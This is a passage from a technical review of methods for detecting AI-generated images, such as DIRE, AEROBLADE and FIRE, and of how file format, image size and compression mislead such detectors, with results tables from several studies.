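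It is also unclear whether going all the way to noise and back helps. Ricker and colleagues tried adding inversion and denoising steps to their autoencoder method, using the matching Stable Diffusion model for each set of images. One or two of the 50 steps made almost no difference to AP, and more steps lowered it noticeably. Using all 50 steps corresponds to DIRE's procedure. However, *R²BD* (2026) reports that real and generated images leave similar residues after a single step of diffusion reconstruction, and that many steps are needed to reveal the difference.

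The studies probably disagree because they started with different methods. The autoencoder alone already separated Stable Diffusion's images from photographs very well, so extra steps mainly added errors from inexact inversion. A method that depends entirely on the diffusion process doesn't start with that separation. Ricker and colleagues also used a fixed distance as their score, and a trained classifier might extract more information from a full reconstruction.

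### DIRE with a retrained classifier

Two later studies trained DIRE's classifier again from scratch, with very different results.

Kang and colleagues reconstructed images with Stable Diffusion 1 and trained on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 part of GenImage. They altered the training images in many ways, including JPEG compression at random quality, which should make differences in file format a less reliable clue. The table gives accuracy and AUC on each generator.

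| Test generator | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.96 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.91 | 99.94 |
| Wukong | 99.79 | 99.99 |
| GLIDE | 59.26 | 90.42 |
| ADM | 51.78 | 71.45 |
| Midjourney | 51.03 | 78.65 |
| BigGAN | 50.88 | 61.12 |
| VQDM | 50.18 | 62.49 |
| Mean | 70.35 | 83.01 |

The classifier was nearly perfect on Stable Diffusion and its close relative Wukong, but close to useless on the other generators at the normal threshold. All the photographs come from ImageNet, and the classifier must have labeled almost all of them correctly to score so high in the first three rows. Its errors in the other rows were therefore probably generated images that it labeled real, the same one-sided failure as the ProGAN classifier's. The AUC of 90.42 on GLIDE means that a better threshold would have helped a lot there, but it would have helped much less on BigGAN and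 VQDM.

GenImage stores the output of all eight generators as PNG, so a detector that relied on file format should have recognised all of them. The pattern instead suggests that this classifier learned something specific to Stable Diffusion, perhaps how closely the model reproduces images from its own family. This would support the first premise and be evidence against transfer.

The reconstruction step didn't help overall, either. Under the same training conditions, a modern CNN given the images themselves averaged 75.40%, and a classifier on frozen CLIP features averaged 79.11%. JPEG compression of the test images at quality 90 reduced DIRE's mean accuracy to 52.79% and its AUC to 70.83%, even though training had included compression. When Kang and colleagues tried the same classifier on ForenSynths, an older test set of mostly GAN images, it averaged 52.42%.

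Qi and colleagues got far better results. They kept ADM as the reconstruction model and trained the classifier on three sets of images in turn. The table shows mean accuracy over 12 combinations of generator and photo collection, most of which were absent from training.

| Training photographs and generator | Training images | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ADM | 80,000 | 99.37 |
| LAION, Kandinsky 3 | 20,000 | 92.96 |
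| LAION, SDXL | 20,000 | 94.83 |

LAION is a large collection of web images. Kandinsky 3 and SDXL are latent diffusion models. The lowest single result was 73.5%, on PNDM bedrooms after training on Kandinsky 3. The classifiers trained on LAION photographs averaged 92.94% on three GANs.

These results cannot restore confidence in DIRE, because Qi and colleagues deliberately kept the original setup, in which photographs were JPEGs and generated images were PNGs. They augmented the training images only by cropping and flipping, so nothing discouraged the classifier from using the file format to tell them apart. This may explain much of the difference from Kang and colleagues' 70%, although the two studies also used different reconstruction models and training images.

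Qi and colleagues ran a check with consistent formats, but on their own detector, which rebuilds each image twice and uses both the ordinary DIRE image and the change in error between the two rounds. They replaced the training photographs with others distributed as PNGs, so that the whole training set was lossless. The table compares mean accuracy on the same five text-to-image generators.

| Training generator | JPEG photographs, PNG fakes | All PNG | All PNG in training, test images at JPEG 95 | All PNG in training, test images at JPEG 75 |
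|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky 3 | 100 | 94.09 | 92.09 | 83.15 |
| SDXL | 99.84 | 93.81 | 90.13 | 75.46 |

Removing the format difference lowered accuracy by about six points, so the difference had inflated the score, but most of the accuracy remained. Difference images from a diffusion model can therefore help identify generated pictures when the file types match. However, this test still does not isolate reconstruction quality. A photograph distributed as a PNG may once have been a JPEG, and its compression marks would remain. The two classes also differed in subject and style, because the generated images came from prompts written for Midjourney and the photographs were a random sample of the web. A difference image still shows the outlines of the scene, so it may preserve some of those differences.

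No published study seems to have retrained DIRE by itself with the photographs, generated images and difference images all in the same format.

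## Reconstruction through an autoencoder and later variants

*AEROBLADE*, a reconstruction method from the team that found DIRE's file-format problem, rebuilds the image using only a latent diffusion model's autoencoder. It skips the diffusion steps, so it needs less compute than DIRE. It also has no trained classifier, which was the part of DIRE that had learned to rely on file format.

### One pass through the autoencoder

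A latent diffusion model uses a decoder to produce its final image, so at least one latent code decodes to exactly that image. If the encoder finds a code close to it, decoding returns nearly the same image. A photograph may have no code that reproduces it exactly. Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder reduces a 512 by 512 colour image from 786,432 values to 16,384, and the decoder has to fill in the detail lost in compression.

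AEROBLADE turns this difference into a test with four steps:

1. Encode the image with one generator's autoencoder, then decode the result.
2. Measure the distance between the image and its copy.
3. Repeat this with every other autoencoder available.
4. Keep the smallest distance, and label the image generated if it is below a threshold.

If $E_i$ and $D_i$ are the encoder and decoder of autoencoder $i$, and $d$ is the distance, the score is

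$$\Delta_{\min}(x)=\min_i\; d\bigl(x,\,D_i(E_i(x))\bigr).$$

The distance is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which aims to match human judgements of how alike two pictures look. LPIPS runs both images through a neural network trained to name objects in photographs, here VGG16. At five of the network's layers, it compares the internal values position by position, gives each channel a learned weight, and averages the differences over the image. The distance is the sum of the five averages.

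AEROBLADE worked best with the second LPIPS layer alone, which responds to fine detail. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.1, the full LPIPS distance gave an AP of 95.9, while the mean squared difference between pixels gave 53.4, close to chance.

The table shows invented distances for three images, with a threshold of 0.010.

| Image | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 2 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Smallest | Verdict |
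|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated street scene | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.006 | generated (right) |
| Photograph of a street | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.031 | real (right) |
| Photograph of a clear sky | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.008 | generated (wrong) |

The smallest distance is also a clue to the image's source. In the first row, it suggests a generator that uses Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder. The last row shows a weakness of the method, since a clear sky has little detail to lose in reconstruction.

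### Results with a matching autoencoder

Ricker and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs from LAION and 1,000 images from each of seven generators. The table gives AP for each autoencoder alone and for the smallest of the three distances.

| Generator | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 2 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 99.2 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 97.9 |
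| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.1 | 72.2 | 55.2 | 97.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.7 | 99.6 | 62.3 | 99.4 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Midjourney 4 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 99.9 |
| Midjourney 5 | 93.3 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 99.7 |
| Midjourney 5.1 | 92.4 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 99.6 |

The last column averages 99.2. At a threshold that flags 5% of the photographs, AEROBLADE caught between 96.3% and 99.9% of each generator's images.

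On images from Stable Diffusion 1.1, the method was almost perfect with the matching autoencoder and nearly useless with Kandinsky's. A difference in file format could not easily produce this pattern. If the method had only picked up compression in the photographs, all three autoencoders should have worked about equally well.

Midjourney has not published its autoencoder, but Stable Diffusion 2's gave the smallest distance for 99.5% to 99.9% of Midjourney images, so Midjourney probably used that autoencoder or a closely related one. Even the wrong autoencoders did well on these images, though, so something besides a matching decoder seems to have helped. The Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky images came from prompts that described the photographs, whereas the Midjourney images came from the company's public Discord server. The Midjourney images may have been smoother or less detailed than the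 photographs, which would make them easier for any autoencoder to rebuild.

Adding denoising steps, as DIRE does, lowered AP, most of all when the distance came from LPIPS's later layers.

### When the matching autoencoder is missing

The match has to be very close. Pandey notes that the autoencoder released with Stable Diffusion 2 has the same encoder as Stable Diffusion 1 but a retrained decoder. The drop from 99.2 to 71.6 in the first row of the table therefore comes from the decoder change alone. In one of Pandey's examples, an image from SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, changed three times as much under version 0.9 of SDXL's autoencoder as under version 1.0. Pandey identified the right version only by testing both on images known to come from SDXL, which an investigator with an image of unknown origin could not do.

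*Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (Duan, 2025) found the same dependence in trained classifiers. Duan passed photographs through the autoencoder of one generator at a time and trained a classifier to tell the copies from the originals. Each classifier detected images from the generator whose autoencoder was used in its training but performed poorly on images from other generators. The frequency spectra of the copies resembled those of the matching generator's own images and differed between autoencoders.

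Ricker and colleagues argue that a large enough collection of autoencoders would cover most generators in practice, because popular ones are public and companies often build on them. They also suggest that a company could publish its autoencoder and keep the rest of its model secret. This would work only if companies cooperated and released every version. A larger collection also makes it more likely that a photograph will have a small distance to at least one of its reconstructions. On Stable Diffusion 1.1, using all three autoencoders instead of only the right one lowered AP from 99.2 to 97.9.

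Later tests of AEROBLADE gave widely different results. Yao and colleagues measured its accuracy on high-resolution images. In *FIRE*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared it with their own detector in two rounds of tests and reported AUC.

| Generator | *AEROBLADE*, AP | Yao and colleagues, accuracy | Chu and colleagues, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 99.6–99.9 | 91.5–94.4 | 47.6–48.6 |
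| DALL-E 3 | not tested | 99.4 | 51.2–55.6 |
| SDXL | not tested | 47.8 | 53.2–53.3 |

AEROBLADE's standard set of autoencoders does not include SDXL's, which would explain the poor results on SDXL. The results in the other two rows probably reflect how the researchers prepared the images. Yao and colleagues cropped each image to its centre without resizing it, while Chu and colleagues shrank each image until its shorter side was 256 pixels. Shrinking an image mixes neighbouring pixels and can erase the decoder's trace.

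Generators that denoise pixels directly have no decoder of this kind, so AEROBLADE should fail on them. But Yao and colleagues measured 91.5% accuracy on one such generator, DeepFloyd IF. Pixel diffusion models tend to produce too little fine detail, as Ricker and colleagues' 2022 bedroom comparison showed. The photographs in Yao and colleagues' test were sharp and uncompressed, so AEROBLADE may have separated smooth pictures from detailed ones without detecting any trace of an autoencoder.

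Qi and colleagues got the opposite result, with AEROBLADE reaching 49.75% accuracy on three GANs. But it also scored about 50% in their test on bedroom images from Stable Diffusion 1, whose autoencoder is in AEROBLADE's standard set. They resized the images to 256 by 256 pixels and set the threshold from the scores of their training images. It is therefore unclear from their result whether the missing decoder, the resizing or the threshold caused the failure on GANs.

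### Simple, blurred and compressed images

Some images are easy to reconstruct whether they are real or generated. To measure this, Ricker and colleagues cut images into 128-by-128-pixel patches and estimated each patch's complexity from its file size after strong JPEG compression. Reconstruction error rose with complexity in photographs, but rose much less in generated images. The method is therefore most informative on foliage, crowds or lettering, and least on plain walls, skies and logos, where both kinds of image have small errors.

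This also makes it possible to look for generated regions within a photograph. When Ricker and colleagues replaced a rectangle in a photograph with output from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a map of the error showed that the autoencoder reproduced the rectangle unusually well. The contrast was clearest where the surroundings were complex.

Blurring a photograph removes the detail that makes it hard to reconstruct, so its reconstruction error drops. According to Pandey, detectors that rely on this error flag such photographs as generated. Pandey avoided this by measuring the change between an image and its reconstruction in the middle layers of DINOv3, where blur makes an image look more like a photograph. However, this also makes blurred generated images harder to detect. In versions with a trained classifier, a mild blur, or one resize followed by JPEG compression, reduced detection by 19 to 27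 percentage points.

Ordinary processing can also hide the decoder's trace. Duan found that JPEG compression, resizing and added noise obscured the characteristic spectrum of Stable Diffusion 2's images. None of the autoencoders Pandey tried recovered the signal on Chameleon, a collection of images from the web. *AEROBLADE* reported more favourable results. On compressed, cropped, blurred or noisy images, its method beat Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector in most settings, but not Corvi and colleagues' classifier, which had been trained on damaged images from a latent diffusion model.

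Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) also found, in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, that deliberate, imperceptible changes to generated images can make such detectors label them real.

### Comparing single steps

Other methods keep the diffusion model but avoid rebuilding the whole image. SeDID (Ma and colleagues, 2023) compares individual denoising steps instead of comparing the original with the final copy. Ma and colleagues tested it only on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and its results depended heavily on the step they chose. Ricker and colleagues adapted the variant without a classifier to latent diffusion and supplied the matching model wherever one was public. Its average precision was 78.3 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but 48.4 on version 1.1, and about 40 or lower on Midjourney.

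Luo, Du and colleagues (2024), in *LaRE²*, work with the compressed code. They add a known amount of noise $\epsilon$ to an image's code $z_0$, let Stable Diffusion 1.5 estimate that noise once, and square the error. Averaging over $n$ random draws of noise gives

$$\mathrm{LaRE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\epsilon_i-\epsilon_\theta\bigl(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_i,\;t\bigr)\Bigr)^2 .$$

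With four draws, this was eight times as fast as DIRE. It also avoids the errors that build up when a method turns an image fully into noise and back. Even after this single step, photographs had larger reconstruction errors on average than generated images. As with AEROBLADE, though, the error was larger in detailed regions, so it also depends on the picture's content.

Luo and colleagues use the error to guide which parts of the image a classifier weights more heavily, rather than relying on the error alone. The table shows what each input contributed when they trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and averaged the results over GenImage's eight generators.

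| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 73.1 | 92.3 |
| Error only | 66.2 | 68.3 |
| Both, simply joined | 76.8 | 93.5 |
| Image, weighted by the error | 84.5 | 99.5 |

Reconstruction error alone was less useful for detection than the image alone. Combining them improved detection a lot, especially the ranking of generated images above real ones. On BigGAN, average precision (AP) reached 99.7 but accuracy was only 63.7%, so the threshold was badly placed. The difference in file format between GenImage's real and generated images may have inflated these scores, although the image-only classifier could have used the same clue.

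Qi and colleagues found that transfer can be narrow. When they trained LaRE² on ImageNet pictures from ADM, its accuracy was 100% on other pictures of that kind but 50.0% on bedroom pictures from ADM.

### Adding a caption

FakeInversion, which Cazenavette and colleagues published in 2024, uses Stable Diffusion, guided by a caption of the image, to find the matching noise. A ResNet-50 then takes the original image, the recovered noise and the reconstruction as input, so it can use clues that a difference image would discard. Chu and colleagues trained FakeInversion on LAION photographs and DALL-E 3 images, then tested it on five recent generators, including DALL-E 3. Its mean AUC was 68.8%, compared with 52.4% for DIRE.

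Kang and colleagues point out that FakeInversion uses the caption mainly to make the inversion more stable. In their own method, SARE (Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error), the caption is meant to change the picture. They argue that a short caption covers most of what a generated image contains, because the image came from a prompt, but leaves out much of what a photograph shows. For example, a program might describe a photograph as "a dog running in the snow", and Stable Diffusion would then rebuild it with a different dog. A generated picture should keep most of its content when it is rebuilt.

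To produce this change, SARE adds noise for half of the usual steps, then removes it under strong guidance from the caption. At each step, the model estimates the noise once with the caption, which gives $\epsilon_c$, and once with an empty caption, which gives $\epsilon_0$. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_0+7.5\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_0).$$

If the estimate for one value is 0.30 with the caption and 0.28 without it, the result is $0.28+7.5\times0.02=0.43$. SARE then takes the absolute pixel difference between the original and the copy, and a classifier combines this difference with features of the image.

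After training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SARE averaged 93.17% accuracy on GenImage, compared with 70.35% for DIRE and 89.15% for NPR. It reached 84.47% on ADM and 92.05% on BigGAN, where DIRE was near chance. But GenImage is a favourable test for this idea, because its generated images came from prompts of the form "photo of" followed by an object's name, so a short caption could easily describe them. Longer prompts may produce images that captions describe less fully.

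On ForenSynths, SARE's mean accuracy fell to 71.47%. It scored 46.65% on CRN and 51.56% on DeepFake. Neither generator starts from a text prompt that a caption might recover.

### Removing a band of frequencies

Chu and colleagues found that the autoencoder's error maps for photographs looked most like the image's middle frequencies, which lie between broad areas of colour and the finest noise. Their detector, FIRE, uses a small network to find this band in the image's spectrum and remove it. Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder then rebuilds both the original and the filtered version, and a classifier receives the two error maps. Filtering should reduce the error much more for a photograph than for a generated image, which has less detail that is hard to rebuild.

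FIRE scored 100% on DiffusionForensics, the dataset whose files had skewed DIRE's results. On the five recent generators, its mean AUC was the best in both comparisons, at 72.0% after training with DALL-E 3 and 78.1% after training with Kandinsky 3. When trained with DALL-E 3, it reached an AUC of only 78.3% on DALL-E 3 itself, so transfer was only part of the problem.

The choice of frequency band seems to matter. When Chu and colleagues dropped the part of training that ties the removed frequencies to the error map, the AUC on DALL-E 3 fell to 54.3%.

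### Rebuilding the image twice

Qi and colleagues' difference-in-difference method is meant for strong diffusion models, where the disturbance that reconstruction adds can hide the gap between photographs and generated images. They rebuild the image $x$ to get $x'$, rebuild $x'$ to get $x''$, and subtract the second error from the first:

$$\Delta^2(x)=\lvert x-x'\rvert-\lvert x'-x''\rvert .$$

Suppose each reconstruction makes every pixel one level brighter, and each pixel in a photograph lies half a level above or below the nearest value the model can produce.

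| Pixel | First error | Second error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Photograph, half a level above | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Photograph, half a level below | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

If the photograph has equal numbers of both kinds of pixel, its first error also averages 1.0, the same as the generated image's. The subtraction reveals the half-level gap again. This works only if the disturbance is nearly the same both times, which Qi and colleagues assume in their derivation.

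The detector trains one classifier on the ordinary error and another on the difference, and labels an image real only if both classify it as real. Mean accuracy was 94.55% after training on Kandinsky 3 and 96.42% after training on SDXL, in each case 1.6 points above a retrained DIRE. The second reconstruction increased processing time from 1.35 to 2.46 seconds per image.

The gain also varied with the generator. In a smaller experiment on bedroom images, the difference alone beat DIRE on PNDM, by 81.5% to 67.5%, but lost on ADM, by 69.0% to 84.0%. These comparisons used JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. Qi and colleagues did not include DIRE when they checked matching formats, so it is unclear whether the second reconstruction still helps without the format clue.

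### Modelling real images instead

All these methods need a generative model that resembles the unknown generator in some useful way. *Any-Resolution AI-Generated Image Detection by Spectral Learning*, by Karageorgiou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, presents SPAI, which instead uses a reconstruction model trained only on real images. Generated images should therefore have the larger error.

The model is a vision transformer trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to restore either the coarse or the fine frequencies after they were removed. SPAI keeps this model frozen. It splits a new image into its coarse and fine parts, then compares the model's features for the whole image and the two parts. The features should be similar for a photograph, because the model should be able to restore one part from the other, but they should differ more for a generated image. SPAI does this for many patches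 at full resolution and learns which ones to give the most weight.

The final classifier still needs generated examples, and Karageorgiou and colleagues took them all from one latent diffusion model. Over 13 other generators, SPAI's AUC averaged 91.0%, compared with 85.5% for RINE, the next best detector. On Stable Diffusion 3, RINE fell to 39.1% and SPAI to 75.9%, SPAI's lowest score. Replacing the frozen network with CLIP lowered SPAI's average to 87.6%, so its training on spectra explains only part of its lead over RINE.

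The 91.0% may be somewhat optimistic because Karageorgiou and colleagues compared training settings on the same 13 generators. Other learning rates gave averages between 82.7% and 85.6%, which are not clearly better than RINE's.

SPAI also depends on the image keeping its fine structure. It detected early copies of two generated images that had circulated online, but missed later copies that had passed through another medium, such as a screenshot or a photograph of a screen.

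## File format, size and content as false clues

DIRE's classifier learned to recognise JPEG compression because only one class of its training files had it. Any detector can go wrong in the same way if its real and generated training images differ in something besides their origin. This is called shortcut learning, where a model learns a rule that works on data like its training set but fails on other data. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) gives the example of a network that has mostly seen cows on grassland, so it associates cows with grass and fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

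Training reinforces any feature that reduces the error, including shortcuts. According to *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), models are even biased towards shortcuts because they are simple. A compressed photograph of a cow still shows a cow, so compression should not change a good object recogniser's output. But a detector of generated images has to rely on traces too fine to see, and compression and resizing alter images at that same scale.

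Suppose all the training photographs are JPEGs and all the generated images are PNGs. A classifier that learned only to recognise JPEG compression would label images with it real and images without it generated, so its accuracy would depend entirely on which test images had been JPEG-compressed.

| Test photographs | Test generated images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | PNG | 100% |
| JPEG | JPEG | 50% |
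| PNG | PNG | 50% |
| PNG | JPEG | 0% |

The first row would hold for every generator, seen or unseen, so a classifier that relied on it would appear to transfer perfectly. The classifier isn't given the file's name, but JPEG compression leaves traces in the pixel values that remain even after the picture is saved as a PNG.

### Format and size in GenImage

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that the real and generated images in GenImage differ in format and size. The real images are JPEG photographs from ImageNet, most of them compressed at quality 96. Their sizes vary but are typically around 450 by 450 pixels. The generated images are all PNGs, and all images from the same generator are the same size.

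| Generators | Width and height in pixels |
|---|---|
| Midjourney | 1,024 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Wukong | 512 |
| GLIDE, ADM, VQDM | 256 |
| BigGAN | 128 |

Grommelt and colleagues checked whether detectors used the file format by training a ResNet-50 on each generator's part of GenImage and testing it on all eight parts. When they compressed the generated test images at quality 95, mean accuracy fell to 53.91%, and nearly all the errors were generated images labelled real.

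That result could also be due to compression destroying real evidence of generation. *CO-SPY* (2025), for example, found that JPEG compression greatly reduces the high-frequency differences between real and generated images. To rule this out, Grommelt and colleagues repeated the test on photographs alone, which have no traces of generation to lose. They ran the detector trained on Midjourney images on portraits from FFHQ, which come as PNGs. It labelled 80.45% of the uncompressed portraits real, 94.84% after compression at quality 95, and 100% at quality 60, so compression by itself made the detector more likely to label an image real.

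A ResNet-50 classifier can detect an image's original size even though it receives every image at 224 by 224 pixels, because different amounts of resizing leave different traces. A typical photograph shrinks to half its width, a Midjourney image shrinks to less than a quarter, and a BigGAN image grows by a factor of 1.75. Cropping instead of resizing avoids these traces, but objects then appear bigger in crops from large images than in crops from small ones, which is also a clue to the original size.

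Grommelt and colleagues checked whether detectors use image size as a clue by testing them on photographs of different sizes, after removing the file format difference from the training data. The detector trained on BigGAN made its errors mainly on very small photographs, 100 to 150 pixels on a side. The one trained on Midjourney did worse on large photographs. The one trained on Stable Diffusion showed no clear trend, probably because the generated images in its training data were about as large as most of the photographs.

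### Retraining on matched files

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors without these differences. They first removed just the difference in format by keeping only photographs compressed at quality 96 and compressing an equal number of generated images at the same quality. The table gives mean accuracy across all pairs of training and test generators.

| Compression of test images | Original training data | All at quality 96 |
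|---|---|---|
| Quality 95 | 53.91 | 67.17 |
| Quality 80 | 50.62 | 59.37 |
| Quality 60 | 50.58 | 55.07 |

The detectors became much more robust to compression, but transfer between generators improved only slightly. Grommelt and colleagues were surprised that it improved at all, because every part of GenImage has the same format difference, and removing it should have taken away a clue that worked on all of them. They suggest that some diffusion models reproduce the JPEG patterns in their training photographs, as Corvi and colleagues had observed. The detectors might then have learned to distinguish real compression marks from one generator's reproduction of them, which would help little with other generators.

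The second round also matched the sizes of real and generated images. It used only the three generators that produce 512-pixel images, and only photographs with sides between 450 and 550 pixels. Each ImageNet category had equal numbers of real and generated images. These restrictions cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. The table shows mean accuracy across GenImage for ResNet-50 and for Swin-T, a vision transformer.

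| Training generator | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, matched | Swin-T, original | Swin-T, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.16 | 83.90 | 74.14 | 85.90 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.27 | 83.39 | 74.93 | 86.80 |
| Wukong | 71.61 | 80.93 | 73.20 | 84.80 |
| Mean | 71.68 | 82.74 | 74.09 | 85.83 |

Both networks gained more than 11 points with less than a quarter of the data, and ResNet-50 gained as much as 41.29 points on a single pair of generators. The researchers matched format and size at the same time, and they also balanced the categories, changed how they cropped the images, and compressed the PNG test images at quality 96. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much each change contributed, though the small effect of matching format alone suggests that size mattered a great deal.

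In one exception, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, whose images are also 512 pixels wide. Their earlier success there had come partly from the shared image size.

Compressing training images at random qualities, as in the ProGAN recipe, weakens the format clue but does not remove it, because the photographs are then compressed twice and the generated images once, and a second round of JPEG compression leaves its own traces. Saving all images through one identical JPEG procedure, as *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) does, has the same problem if the photographs were already JPEGs.

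### Compression history in ForenSynths

Grommelt and colleagues point out that most of the photographs in ForenSynths were JPEGs before Wang and colleagues resized them and saved them as PNGs. The photographs therefore differ from the generated images in compression history, even though their format and size match. In *Combating Dataset Misalignment for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Real World*, Choi, Jung and Woo (2025) examined such mismatches in widely used datasets, which included ForenSynths according to the *BIAS-ID* paper. They report that the mismatches make detectors rely too heavily on compression, and that aligning the two classes improves robustness and transfer.

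In *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World*, Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) measured how much compression affects detection. They took 1,500 real and 1,500 StyleGAN images from ForenSynths, compressed only the generated ones, and tested four detectors trained on ProGAN without JPEG augmentation. One was their own detector, LaDeDa, which scores patches of 9 by 9 pixels and averages the scores.

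| Detector | Accuracy, uncompressed | Accuracy, fakes at quality 90 | AP, uncompressed | AP, fakes at quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN classifier | 83.3 | 50.1 | 96.2 | 83.4 |
| Frozen CLIP features | 88.0 | 66.5 | 98.5 | 90.3 |
| NPR | 97.6 | 50.1 | 99.8 | 43.0 |
| LaDeDa | 100 | 52.9 | 100 | 68.1 |

NPR's AP fell to 43.0, and to 36.8 at quality 70, so it ranked the compressed fakes as more likely to be real than the photographs. If compression had only erased the traces of generation, the detectors would have ranked the images at random, with an AP near 50. This supports the suspicion that NPR's near-perfect scores came partly from compression history. The evidence against the CLIP-based detector is weaker, since it still ranked most of the fakes as more likely to be fake than the photographs.

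### Orientation and subject matter

Orientation can mislead a detector even when the two classes match closely. Lorch and Böhme (2024), in *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?*, rotated photographs by random multiples of 90 degrees, passed them through SDXL's autoencoder, and trained a CNN to separate the copies from the originals. The CNN reached 100% accuracy on new images of the same kind. When they rotated the test images by 90 degrees, accuracy fell to 67%, because the CNN still recognised nearly all the photographs but only 34.9% of the copies. With DALL-E Mini's autoencoder, detection of the copies fell only from 99.9% to 97.9%.

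The difference arises because the spectrum of SDXL's copies has a high-frequency trace along the vertical axis but not the horizontal one. The detector had therefore learned a real trace of generation, but in one direction only. Someone could try to evade it by generating a scene on its side and then turning it upright. Training on rotated images should help, though most developers of these detectors leave them out.

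Subject matter and style are harder to match than format. In GenImage, the prompts name ImageNet's categories, but Stable Diffusion was trained on web images from LAION, so a detector may partly learn how LAION's style differs from ImageNet's. Fixed generation settings can have a similar effect. *CO-SPY* found that detection accuracy was 5% higher for images made with 50 denoising steps than for images made with 10.

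One way to test whether content is a false clue is to scramble it and see whether transfer improves. Zhou, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Semantic Features*, replaced each pixel value $v$, from 0 to 255, with

$$\phi(v)=v-256\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{v}{256},\,2\right),$$

where the quotient is rounded to two decimal places. Three neighbouring pixels in a smooth sky with values 100, 101 and 102 become 0.16, 1.16 and −0.40. The gradual change disappears, while equal pixels remain equal. A ResNet-50 trained on four ProGAN categories with this mapping averaged 4.7 points more than NPR on nine other GANs. Randomly chosen replacement values worked about as well, so disrupting the order of brightness values mattered more than the particular formula.

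Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector improved because it could no longer rely on content. However, the mapping also magnifies differences of a single brightness level, which compression alters, so some of the gain could come from detecting differences in compression.

### Bias and lack of robustness

A detector's accuracy can fall after compression because compression erases the evidence, which is a lack of robustness, or because it systematically pushes the detector's scores toward one class, which is bias. Ricker and colleagues argue that developers can usually avoid bias by matching their training data, but that strong enough compression may make detection impossible for anyone.

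They separate the two by looking at scores instead of accuracy. Let $C(x)$ be the detector's score for image $x$, from 0 for real to 1 for generated, and let $T_l$ be a transformation at level $l$, such as JPEG at quality 80. The score shift is

$$\Delta_{T_l}(x)=C(T_l(x))-C(x).$$

A negative shift is a move toward "real". For each of $n$ levels, let $r_l$ be the average shift of the real images and $f_l$ that of the generated images. The aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS) adds the two averages at each level, ignores the sign of the sum, and takes the mean over the levels:

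$$\mathrm{ATS}=\frac{|r_1+f_1|+|r_2+f_2|+\dots+|r_n+f_n|}{n}.$$

If a detector only becomes less certain, real images score higher and generated ones lower, so the two averages cancel, but they add up if both classes' scores move in the same direction. ATS ranges from 0 to 2, with higher values meaning more bias. Accuracy can fail to reveal this bias, as a hypothetical detector shows.

| Image | Score, uncompressed | Score, light JPEG | Score, strong JPEG |
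|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Photograph B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Generated image C | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Generated image D | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Light compression lowers every score by 0.35 and strong compression by 0.50. The sums are 0.70 and 1.00, so ATS is 0.85. But someone who tested only light compression would conclude that it makes the detector perfect.

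### The same photographs with different compression

To test the measure, Ricker and colleagues trained three classifiers on frozen CLIP features, using the same 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX. For detector (a), they compressed both classes at random qualities. For (b), they compressed only the photographs, at quality 80, and for (c) only the generated images. The table gives the average shift for each class and the overall ATS after they compressed test images at a range of qualities.

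| Detector | Real images | Generated images | Overall ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Both classes compressed | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| (b) Only photographs compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| (c) Only generated images compressed | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

Compression pushed detector (b) toward "real" and detector (c) toward "generated", as expected from their training data. The usual robustness test, which compresses both classes equally and reports accuracy, gave similar results for (b) and (c) despite their opposite errors. Frozen features evidently don't prevent this kind of shortcut. Detector (a) also benefited from varied compression in training, so matching alone doesn't explain its low score.

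### An audit of six published detectors

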